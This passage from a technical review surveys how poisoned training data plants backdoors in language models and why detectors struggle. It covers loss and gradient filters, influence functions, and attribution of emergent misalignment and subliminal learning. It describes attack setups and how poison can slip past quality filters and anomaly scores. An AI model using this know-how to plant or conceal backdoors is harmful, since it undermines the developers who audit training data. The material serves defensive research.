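Training on 250 poisoned documents was not enough to teach this behavior. No finished agent issued the command in any of five runs. These documents were short, about 200 tokens each, so matching the volume of text in Souly and colleagues' 250 takes roughly 2,100 of them. A 4-billion-weight model trained with 2,500, using the rare-string trigger, issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts in 32 attempts. The number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on what the model has to learn.

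### How far one document moves the average loss

A rough calculation can partly substitute for the missing loss curves. This illustrative calculation uses the poisoned document from Souly and colleagues and the batch size and noise level from *K2-Horizon*.

The average poisoned document in the gibberish experiment had 1,680 tokens. Suppose each one costs the model 11 nats more than normal. (A random choice among 200,000 possible tokens has a surprise of ln 200,000, or about 12.2 nats, while ordinary text costs the flagship about 1.) In one of the flagship's batches, the document raises the average loss by

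1,680 × 11 / 33,554,432 ≈ 0.0006 nats

The flagship's loss usually fluctuates by about 0.012 nats, some 20 times the effect of one poisoned document. About 110 poisoned documents would have to land in the same batch to start a spike episode, which requires a z-score above 5.

A smaller batch dilutes the document less. The smallest K2-Horizon model used batches of 4,194,304 tokens late in training, and in a batch of that size the same document raises the average by 0.0044 nats. That is more than a third of the larger batch's noise of 0.012 nats, but smaller batches also have noisier averages. If the noise comes from the random choice of text, it grows with the square root of the reduction in batch size, to about 0.034 nats, which is about eight times the document's effect.

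The assumption of 11 nats is probably too high. A typical document contained around 650 random choices, worth about 7,900 nats in total, while the calculation assumes 18,480. The models' tokenizer presumably split many of the random tokens into several pieces, and the later pieces of a word are easier to predict. A model that had never been trained on such text might have a total loss above 7,900 nats, but any figure below the assumed 11 would make the document even harder to detect.

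The estimate also covers only the loss. Averaging dilutes a document's gradient by the same proportion as its loss, but a gibberish document's gradient could be unusually large to begin with, and neither study measured it.

### Why a per-example log would show more

The same reasoning applies to units smaller than a batch. The table below uses the same 11 nats and assumes that all the noise comes from independent pieces of text.

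| Loss averaged over | Tokens | Rise from one gibberish document (nats) | Usual fluctuation (nats) | Rise ÷ fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flagship batch | 33,554,432 | 0.0006 | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| A smaller batch | 4,194,304 | 0.0044 | 0.034 | 0.13 |
| One training sequence | 8,192 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| The document alone | 1,680 | 11 | 1.7 | 6.5 |

A document that has no visible effect on the batch average has a far higher value than its neighbors when the software logs each document separately. It stands out less when the software logs whole sequences, because ordinary text fills the rest of the sequence.

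Real web text is messier than the text assumed in the table, though. It includes spam, damaged files and long strings of codes, much of which is also hard for a model to predict. Souly and colleagues warn that searching for anomalies may therefore produce false positives. When only 250 documents in a whole training set are poisoned, false alarms would far outnumber them even at a low false-positive rate.

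Developers already remove a lot of junk before training, and this may remove crude poison too. The poisoned texts in *Winter Soldier* (2025) looked unnatural, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

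Fluent poison is the harder case. Graf and colleagues simulated what happens to text that an attacker posts in the comments under web pages. Only 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled had comments, 72 percent of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of the resulting pages passed the filters of a modern training pipeline:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. The filters passed 7.2 percent of pages with natural comments, only slightly more than the share of poisoned pages they passed, so they did little to separate the two.

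Poisoned data may even have lower loss than clean data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which the poisoned inputs were easier to predict than the clean ones. In one dataset, a filter that removed the most surprising inputs, set to flag at most 5 percent of the clean ones, caught 2.8 percent of the poison. Random selection would have done about as well or better. After two passes of fine-tuning, the poisoned outputs also had lower loss than the clean ones. A detector that looks for high loss had an ROC-AUC between 0.000 and 0.029, so one that looks for low loss would have separated them almost perfectly. But a developer has to know whether to look for high or low loss, and these models had seen their poison repeatedly, which may not happen in pretraining.

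### What these experiments leave untested

The largest model in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion weights. K2-Horizon's flagship has 375 billion and trained on 58 times as much text. At that scale, 250 poisoned documents would average one per 1,800 batches. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, and the largest model in the agent experiments had only 4 billion weights.

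Evidence on how model size affects backdoors is also mixed. In the agent study, larger models kept more of the planted behavior through clean fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. The two studies used different behaviors and training data, so both results can be right, but neither is a safe basis for predicting what a much larger model would do.

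The planted behaviors were also simple: producing gibberish, changing language, preferring a company or repeating a fixed command. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* leaves open whether pretraining poison could teach a coding agent to insert a subtle vulnerability suited to each program it edits. Such a behavior might need far more poison, which would give a detector more to find.

The biggest gap is that neither the 250-document study nor the agent study tested whether a detector could find the poison from the run's telemetry. *GradSentry* (2026), which uses the gradients of individual examples to look for backdoors, worked in fine-tuning, but its use in pretraining still needs investigation.

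*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) pairs each poisoned model with a clean one of the same architecture, trained on the same number of tokens with the same schedule. Comparing each pair's logs would show directly what poison does to the loss. A developer in the middle of a real run has no clean model to compare with, and the difference could be tiny. Under the same 11-nat assumption, 250 gibberish documents would raise the average loss over the 13-billion-weight model's whole run by about 0.00002 nats.

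## Scoring each training example by its loss or gradient

Batch averages hide a single poisoned document, so an alternative is to score each training example and remove the most suspicious ones. The score can come from the example's loss, its gradient or the activations it produces. Researchers developed many of these methods on small image classifiers, where an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a pattern to some training images and changing their labels.

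### Poison that models learn quickly

In many image backdoors, every poisoned image has the same pattern and the same label. A network can learn that rule more easily than it can learn to tell cats from dogs. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images under nine attacks. In all nine, the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). The paper's defense, ABL, picks out low-loss examples early and then makes the model unlearn them. The paper also cautioned that some poisoned images can keep a high loss even when the average across all poisoned images is low.

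*BackdoorBench* (2024) later found exceptions. Under BadNets, one of the oldest attacks, the loss on poisoned images sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, yet the model still learned the backdoor. Gradient norms were more consistent in those experiments, with poisoned images having much larger norms than clean ones at every proportion of poison, especially early in training.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) found in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that some clean images end training with a loss as low as that of the poisoned ones, so no fixed cutoff separates the two groups. They tested ABL in 18 combinations of attack, network and image collection, usually with 10 percent of the images poisoned. ABL reduced the attack success rate to about 10 percent or less in 16 combinations. In the other two, the rates were 56 and 99.99 percent.

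Their own method, HARVEY, deliberately trains a model to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else. It starts with the half of the data that has the lowest loss, trains on that half, makes the model unlearn the rest, and then splits the data again. To split it, HARVEY replaces the usual loss, −log p, with

loss = C · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the image's label and C is a constant. This loss always lies between 0 and C, so HARVEY can cut at C/2, which corresponds to a probability of 50 percent. Across the same 18 combinations it found at least 98.5 percent of the poisoned images and kept attack success below 2 percent. In the worst case, about half of the images it removed were clean, which implies a false positive rate of about 11 percent.

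Some attacks call for the opposite search, for examples with high loss. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that leaves every image untouched and changes 3 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A classifier trained on those labels mistook 99.7 percent of trucks with the trigger pattern for deer. Wrong labels tend to have high loss, but to catch 90 percent of the changed ones, a filter based on loss would have had to delete 14,382 images whose labels were unchanged. In a version of the attack that made the classifier mistake dogs for cats, it would have had to delete 29,393, or 61 percent of all the images with unchanged labels.

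Other methods look for unusual groups among a trained model's activations. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poison. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, finds the direction in which a class varies most and flags the images that lie far along it. SPECTRE adds statistics that outliers cannot easily distort. When Dey and Islam tried all three on the truck attack, they had to delete between 8,555 and 11,145 clean images to catch 90 percent of the poison. On the dog attack, spectral signatures and SPECTRE failed to catch 90 percent even after deleting half of every class.

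A method that compares each image with its label can fail because the network it examines has already learned to fit the wrong labels. Dey and Islam showed this with a test that counts how many of an image's nearest neighbors have a different label. On the dog attack, the test had a ROC-AUC of 0.546, barely better than guessing, when it used activations from the poisoned network. It reached 0.995 with activations from the same kind of network trained on clean labels. A defender would not have this clean network, but activations from DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on the labels, gave 0.967.

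Switching to DINOv2 did not help activation clustering or spectral signatures, which look for structure within a class and don't compare images with their labels. On the dog attack, activation clustering's ROC-AUC within the target class fell from 0.903 to 0.122. Dey and Islam explain that these two methods depend on structure that the poisoned network creates because it has learned the trigger.

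### How GradSentry scores an example

*GradSentry*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, scores fine-tuning examples before the model trains on them, so the poison has not yet changed the model that does the scoring. It looks at the output layer, the part of a language model that turns an internal description of the text into a score for every possible next token. For one example, the gradient of this layer is

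G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

At each position t, pₜ lists the probability the model gave each possible token, eₜ has a 1 for the actual token and 0 for the others, and hₜ is the model's internal description of the preceding text. The result is a large table of numbers. To save time, GradSentry keeps only an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns.

The software then applies singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value and written σ. GradSentry takes the 16 strongest patterns, turns their strengths into shares, and computes how evenly the total is spread:

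sⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₁₆)

H = −(1 / ln 16) · Σⱼ sⱼ ln sⱼ

This is the normalized entropy. It is 0 if a single pattern accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. If eight are equally strong and the other eight are absent, it is ln 8 / ln 16, or 0.75.

To choose a threshold, GradSentry draws a smooth density curve showing how common each score is. If the data contain poison, the curve should have one peak for clean examples and another, at higher entropy, for poisoned ones. GradSentry sets the threshold at the lowest point between the peaks and removes every example that scores above it. If it finds no clear dip, it sets the threshold at 0.7.

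The team thinks a poisoned example spreads its gradient over more patterns because it has to teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and response. Answer length might also explain the difference. Each token adds one pattern to the sum, so if only a three-token answer counts toward the loss, the entropy cannot exceed ln 3 / ln 16, or 0.40. All the attacks in the main tests added the same sentence, an invitation to click a malicious link, to answers that are often short. Testing clean answers as long as the poisoned ones would help separate the two explanations.

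The main tests combined four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, giving 16 settings. The model was Llama-2-7B, and 10 percent of the examples were poisoned. Without a defense, the attack success rate ranged from 50 to 99.5 percent. In all 16 settings, GradSentry found every poisoned example and the attack success rate fell to zero.

GradSentry's precision was less consistent. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). It was above 97 percent on three of the datasets but between 70 and 73 percent on WebQA, a set of 3,401 web-search questions. The table compares GradSentry on WebQA with CUBE, which clusters internal representations of the examples, and GraCeFul, which clusters their gradients. The first two columns of figures are for an attack that uses rare words as triggers, and the precision is calculated from the published recall and F1.

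| Filter | Recall | Precision | Clean examples flagged when the data contain no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 100% | 35% | 20.6% |
| GraCeFul | 88.5% | 100% | 47.5% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 56% | 10.6% |

GraCeFul missed 39 of the 340 poisoned examples, but the backdoor still failed completely. It flagged no clean examples when poison was present, but on entirely clean data it flagged almost half the examples, perhaps because clustering methods tend to find two groups even when neither is poison. A developer who doesn't know whether their data is poisoned needs a filter that works in both cases, and GradSentry was the best of the three on clean data.

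### False alarms at the scale of pretraining

GradSentry's results on WebQA allow a rough estimate of what would happen with much rarer poison. Since recall was 100 percent, an F1 of 71.5 percent implies

P = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.715 / 1.285 ≈ 0.556

GradSentry flagged about 611 examples, of which 340 were poisoned and 271 were clean. WebQA had 3,061 clean examples, so the false positive rate was about 8.9 percent.

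Nobody has tested GradSentry on pretraining data, so the table below is an extrapolation. The largest model in the 250-document experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents at 1,680 tokens each. The table applies three false positive rates from GradSentry's tests to a collection of that size, assuming the filter catches all 250 poisoned documents.

| Source of the false positive rate | Rate | Clean documents flagged | Clean documents flagged per poisoned one |
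|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA, 10 percent poisoned | 8.9% | 13.7 million | 55,000 |
| Natural Questions (search queries), no poison | 0.58% | 900,000 | 3,600 |
| FreebaseQA (trivia), no poison | 0.06% | 93,000 | 370 |

Even the lowest rate would produce far too many false alarms to show that somebody had poisoned the data. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.00016 percent, or one in 620,000. GradSentry's test sets had at most 5,000 examples each, which is too few to measure a rate that low. Even if a filter flagged none of 5,000 clean examples, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06 percent.

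Discarding every flagged document without reading it would remove almost none of the text at the lowest rate and about 9 percent at the highest. Because the discarded text would not be a random sample, a filter that removes documents with unusual gradients could eliminate whole kinds of useful writing. Scoring every document also takes a lot of computation.

Checking the flagged items by hand may not solve the problem either. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of the poisoned images that an attacker had altered subtly without changing the label.

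### How well the results transfer

GradSentry's tests also don't show whether its 100 percent recall would hold for poison in pretraining. The rarest poison tested was 1 percent of the data, while 250 poisoned documents in 155 million would be about 6,200 times rarer. Every attack in the main tests also added the same malicious link, which is much easier to define than a false claim or a subtle bug.

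Research on image backdoors suggests that detectors will do worse in new conditions. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73 percent of the defenses they reviewed were tested only on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. Only 58 percent were tested against an attacker who knows how the defense works, which can help the attacker weaken it.

The review team also ran more than 3,000 experiments with published defenses. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, spectral signatures left an average attack success rate of 41 percent when 0.5 percent of the images were poisoned, and 95 percent when 20 percent were. ABL greatly reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images. Meta-Sift was the only defense that did well there, keeping accuracy at roughly 70 percent and attack success below 1 percent, but it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to about 12 percent. The researchers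 used each defense's default settings. Careful tuning might have produced better results, but it usually requires knowing what the poison looks like.

GradSentry's threshold has the same problem. When its developers computed the entropy from a layer in the middle of the network, the best possible threshold gave an F1 of 95 percent. The threshold GradSentry set automatically, without labeled poison, gave 18 percent, the same as flagging every example. The output layer worked much better, but even there the best threshold varied from about 0.70 for some language models to 0.80 for others.

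Detectors can also rank differently when researchers judge them by the models trained after filtering. On the dog attack, Dey and Islam compared Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, with a simpler method that measures how well each image matches the average image of its class in DINOv2's activations. Confident Learning had a higher ROC-AUC, at 0.959 compared with 0.951. They then deleted the 2,728 images chosen by each method and trained new classifiers. The attack still succeeded 67 percent of the time after filtering with Confident Learning, but only 26 percent of the time with the simpler method. ROC-AUC reflects the order of all 50,000 images, but a filter deletes only those at the top of the list, and Confident Learning had put fewer of the mislabeled images there.

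The simpler method deleted 6 percent of the images and reduced the truck attack's success rate to 0.2 percent. On three other pairs of classes, the attack still succeeded on about a quarter of the triggered images. These results come from one dataset and one type of network, and DINOv2 already sorts CIFAR-10's images well without further training. It might do much worse on medical scans or satellite images.

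Another way to improve a filter is to give it a few confirmed examples of the poison. Han and colleagues used 2 poisoned images and 20 clean ones, with 2 from each of CIFAR-10's classes. Their method, SAGE, gives every other image a suspicion score between 0 and 1:

score = Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(τ · similarityⱼ)

The sums run over the 22 confirmed images. The label gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and similarityⱼ measures how closely image j resembles the image under examination. The constant τ controls how much extra weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5.

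The first tests used attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. Between 35 and 51 percent of the images it removed were clean, but it removed at most about 1 percent of all clean images. When Han and colleagues chose the confirmed clean images at random instead of balancing them across classes, SAGE removed several times as many clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, with 100,000 images, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, although the attack success rate fell from 30 to 10 percent.

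SAGE was less effective against backdoors. Its filtering reduced the success rates of four attacks on CIFAR-10 from about 90 percent or more to between 13 and 46 percent. Activation clustering did better than SAGE on one attack, reducing its success rate to 4 percent, but left the other three at 89 percent or higher. SAGE also needs two known poisoned images to start from, so it can help clean a dataset only after someone has discovered the poisoning.

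Another weakness of scoring examples separately is that an example's effect can depend on the rest of the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this in subliminal learning. A teacher model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael, and a student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name, the student answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on other prompts.

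Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists tell the model what to associate with German. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model can attribute the teacher's influence to the task and ignore the name. The clean lists contain the same task without that influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Their simplified mathematical model gives the strength of the learned behavior as

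L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constant a represents the training's resistance to linking the behavior to the task, and c represents its resistance to linking the behavior to the name. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76.

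The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. After training with 500 poisoned images, it misclassified 9.8 percent of triggered digits from unpoisoned classes. When the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the poisoned classes, the figure rose to 60.5 percent.

Clarke and colleagues did not test loss or gradient scores. GradSentry, however, computes each example's entropy separately, so adding the 100,000 clean lists would not change the scores of the 5,000 poisoned lists and could change only the threshold. Training a model on the suspicious lists alone would not expose them either, because it would still answer in English.

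## Tracing a behavior back to the examples that caused it

A harmful example can have an ordinary loss and gradient, in which case the filters in the previous section would let it through. Training data attribution might still rank it highly, because the ranking depends on which behavior the example encourages.

### What an influence score estimates

The obvious way to measure one example's contribution is to retrain the model without it and compare the results, but that takes a whole training run per example. Influence functions use the finished model to estimate how removing the example would change the results. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and researchers adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

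The derivation assumes that training has found the weights θ that minimize the average training loss J(θ). If one training example z now gets a small extra weight ε, the best weights become those that minimize

J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on that example. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇J(θ) + ε · ∇L(z, θ) = 0

When ε was zero, ∇J was zero too. Now the second term is slightly above or below zero, and the weights have to move by some small amount Δθ until ∇J cancels it. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves. Multiplying it by Δθ gives the change in ∇J, so H · Δθ = −ε · ∇L(z), and therefore

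Δθ = −ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last step connects this movement to a query q, such as a harmful answer the model gave. For a small movement, the loss on the query changes by

∇L(q)ᵀ Δθ = −ε · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

(The ᵀ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.) The influence score is the part that doesn't depend on ε:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that giving the example more weight lowers the query's loss, which makes the model more likely to give that answer. Removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so it raises the query's loss by about I/n.

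A hypothetical model with two weights shows why the Hessian, H, matters. The training loss curves steeply along the first weight and gently along the second, so H has diagonal entries of 4 and 0.5 and zeros elsewhere. The query's gradient is (3, 2).

| Example | Gradient | Dot product with query | Cosine with query | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 8 | 0.99 | 5.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 7 | 0.87 | 8.75 |

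The influence score divides each product by the curvature for that weight, which gives (3 × 2)/4 + (2 × 1)/0.5 = 5.5 for A and (3 × 1)/4 + (2 × 2)/0.5 = 8.75 for B. B has more influence even though A's gradient points in almost exactly the same direction as the query's. A's gradient mostly affects the first weight, where even a small change raises the loss on the rest of the data. The second weight can move much further for the same increase in that loss. With 1,000 training examples, removing B would raise the query's loss by about 0.0088 nats, and removing A would raise it by about 0.0055.

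Real networks violate the assumptions behind this formula. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train until the loss reaches a minimum, and that the loss often curves downward in some directions, where the derivation fails. The usual mathematical repairs change what the score measures. According to *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026), the repaired score approximates how the model would respond to extra weight on the example while staying close to its current predictions and weights. That can differ from the effect of retraining the model without the example, so the best tests of attribution do the retraining.

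### Cheaper versions of the score

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For the largest K2-Horizon model, that would be about 1.4 × 10²³ entries, so every practical method simplifies the Hessian or leaves it out.

The simplest option treats the curvature as equal in all directions, which reduces the score to the dot product in the table. Many researchers instead use the cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients so that an example can't rank highly just because its gradient is large. Both would rank A first.

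TracIn uses the same dot product but takes it at several points in training. One step on example z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, and so lowers the query's loss by about η∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these estimates over the saved checkpoints θₖ:

TracIn(z, q) = Σₖ ηₖ · ∇L(q, θₖ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₖ)

This version doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it works only if the developer kept the checkpoints.

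EK-FAC keeps an approximate Hessian by treating each layer separately and describing its curvature with two smaller tables, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its full curvature table would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. The two smaller tables have about 34 million entries in total. The "E" refers to a correction that requires another pass through the training data, and K-FAC is the version without it.

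Other methods save time by compressing the gradients. *LoRIF* (2026) describes one that works on a model with 70 billion weights. On a small model, EK-FAC scored higher than this method on a standard test of attribution quality, but was orders of magnitude slower because it recomputes the training gradients.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplified this method further. For each layer, their software uses random projections to shrink an example's gradient to a table of 32 by 32 numbers. It then keeps only the strongest pattern in that table, which two lists of 32 numbers, u and v, describe completely. The similarity between a training example and a query is

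s(z, q) = Σ over layers (u_z · u_q)(v_z · v_q)

This reduces 1,024 numbers per layer to 64. The software also skips the Hessian and uses only the network's last four blocks of layers. The researchers argue that they don't need the Hessian because they need only a ranking, but the two-weight example shows that leaving it out can change the ranking too. A better argument for their shortcut is how well the filtered data worked when they trained on it.

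### Tracing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a good test for attribution because the harmful answers have no visible connection to the training examples that produced them. Reddy and colleagues used two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the clearly harmful answers. They used these answers as the query and scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by their average similarity to them.

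If the method works, insecure code should score higher. The ROC-AUC was 0.865 for the Mistral model but only 0.604 for Qwen. When the researchers computed the gradients with the original models, before any insecure-code training, it fell to 0.431 and 0.552, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The method therefore detected the connection between insecure code and harmful answers only in models that had already become misaligned.

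Even 0.865 is too low for finding 250 bad documents among a million clean ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1 percent of the clean documents would catch only about 55 of the bad ones. At 0.604 it would catch about 6, and flagging 1 percent of documents at random would catch 2 or 3.

The researchers then tried a less demanding task on a much larger dataset, Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection with 939,343 examples. They scored every example in about an hour on eight processors, using 43,469 unsafe responses from an existing dataset as the query, and removed the 20 percent with the highest scores. They trained three small models on the rest and attacked them with an automated search for text that gets a model to comply with harmful requests.

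| Model | All data | Filtered by a language model's safety ratings | Filtered by gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The figures are attack success rates. The gradient filter did better than the safety ratings on all three models, and the filtered models usually kept about the same scores on tests of general ability. However, removing 40 percent of the data instead of 20 brought Llama's attack success rate back up to 39 percent.

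The filter removed 39 percent of the examples in WildJailbreak, one of Tulu 3's subsets. Strangely, at least one of them was a refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. The filter may have been selecting examples by the subject of the request as well as the harmfulness of the answer, which would also help explain why removing more data made the model less safe.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* whether all harmful examples do equal damage. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to 44 questions were misaligned. To build the query, they had the model answer each question ten times and weighted each answer by how much better or worse it was than the average for that question. This made the query reflect misalignment instead of features that all the answers shared,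 such as being in English.

They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each filter, with different random seeds. Removing a random fifth barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55 percent, so the examples differed in their effects and the scores reflected the difference. EK-FAC did only slightly better than the gradient cosine.

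Filtering barely helped as a repair, though. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent of examples with the lowest scores, about 295 of them, still produced a misalignment rate of about 20 percent, up from less than 5 percent before. A developer who found such a dataset would do better to discard all of it.

WildGuard, a classifier that judges text by its content, separated good advice from bad almost perfectly in a mixture of both, with a ROC-AUC of 0.9998. EK-FAC scored lower, at 0.917, but filtering with it changed the misalignment rate at least as much. Recognizing bad advice is evidently a different task from predicting which bad advice will do the most harm.

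The most harmful examples also differed from model to model. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using scores from Qwen or Llama, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. On two of the three datasets, some pairs of models ranked the examples in roughly opposite orders, whereas the rankings from two runs of the same model with different seeds had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. A laboratory that uses a small model to score data for a large one can't assume the two models' rankings will agree.

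### Using a concept as the query

A query made from one answer includes that answer's irrelevant details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and freedom-of-speech laws. When the researchers grouped the training data by theme, ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences near the top.

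Their alternative is to ask which examples strengthen a concept inside the model. The query is a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil," and the score becomes

I_v(z) = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where a(x) is the model's activation on a test input x. For the revenge question, the top themes were now historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

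The retraining tests used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to math problems. Kowal and colleagues removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model, and had a language model rate how evil its answers were. Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Training on only the top-scoring 10 to 20 percent of examples could produce a model rated more evil than one trained on everything.

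It is about as slow as ordinary influence functions, at nearly 20 minutes per 1,000 examples. A simpler version, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the concept, v · a(z), took 57 seconds. On OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations, the simpler version did best. Training on all the English conversations raised the evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When the model was trained on only the 5 percent that the simpler version ranked safest, the rating was 0.8 and the model followed instructions just as well. But the simpler version sometimes failed completely on the math errors, which don't look evil and so don't activate the concept.

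In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace misalignment back further, to pretraining. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, and found that amplifying some features linked to villainous or manipulative characters could make a model misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most strongly. The top results included fan pages about villains, accounts of abuse and angry political posts.

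Surprisingly, in the retraining test, fine-tuning on the human-written documents, cleaned up and paired with suitable questions, did not make models coherently misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a Gemma model whose answers were incoherent 32 percent of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned the Gemma model on new questions and answers that another language model wrote from the same documents, its misalignment rate was 10.4 percent and it was incoherent less than 10 percent of the time. Questions and answers based on random documents produced a rate of only 4 percent.

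The subject matter clearly contributed. The question-and-answer format or the machine-written style did too, but the experiment couldn't separate their effects. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational. The models' real pretraining data is secret, so the million documents came from a public substitute, and nobody knows whether the models were trained on any of them.

### Harder cases

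In subliminal learning, the training examples contain no visible clues to the behavior they cause. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on student models trained on number lists from teacher models with a favorite animal. The tests used three models with three animals each. The query paired a question about animals with an answer naming the teacher's favorite.

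One filter removed whole lists of numbers from the data. The other kept the lists but excluded individual tokens from the loss, so the student didn't learn to predict those tokens. Filtering by token generally worked better, possibly because only a few tokens in each list carry the preference, and averaging over the list dilutes their scores. For a Qwen student and a teacher that preferred dogs, the 10 percent of tokens with the highest EK-FAC scores had as much effect as the whole dataset.

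For elephants, the same model and method did noticeably worse. EK-FAC's scores for whole lists had no statistically clear effect in three of the nine combinations of model and animal, and almost no method's whole-list scores worked on OLMo except with dogs. The gradient cosine and a variant that subtracts the scores for other animals had no clear effect in more than a third of the settings. The researchers found no consistent explanation, so a developer could not know in advance whether the method would work.

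A different method gave the best results by token. It looks for places where teachers with other favorite animals would have written different numbers, so it requires those other teachers, which a defender who doesn't know what trait to look for can't create. In related work on poisoned fine-tuning data, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the data-only defenses it tested reliably removed the poison. It recommended also examining the model's internals and auditing the model after training.

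Pretraining allows a more controlled test, because researchers can remove all the text that teaches a particular thing. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then removed the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or connected the two names in a fact and trained a second model without them. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set.

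| What the model had learned | Best share of the top ten from the removed set |
|---|---|
| "There are few" but not "there are all" | 86% |
| Word order in questions with "which" | 51% |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" but not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts such as a country's capital | 35% |

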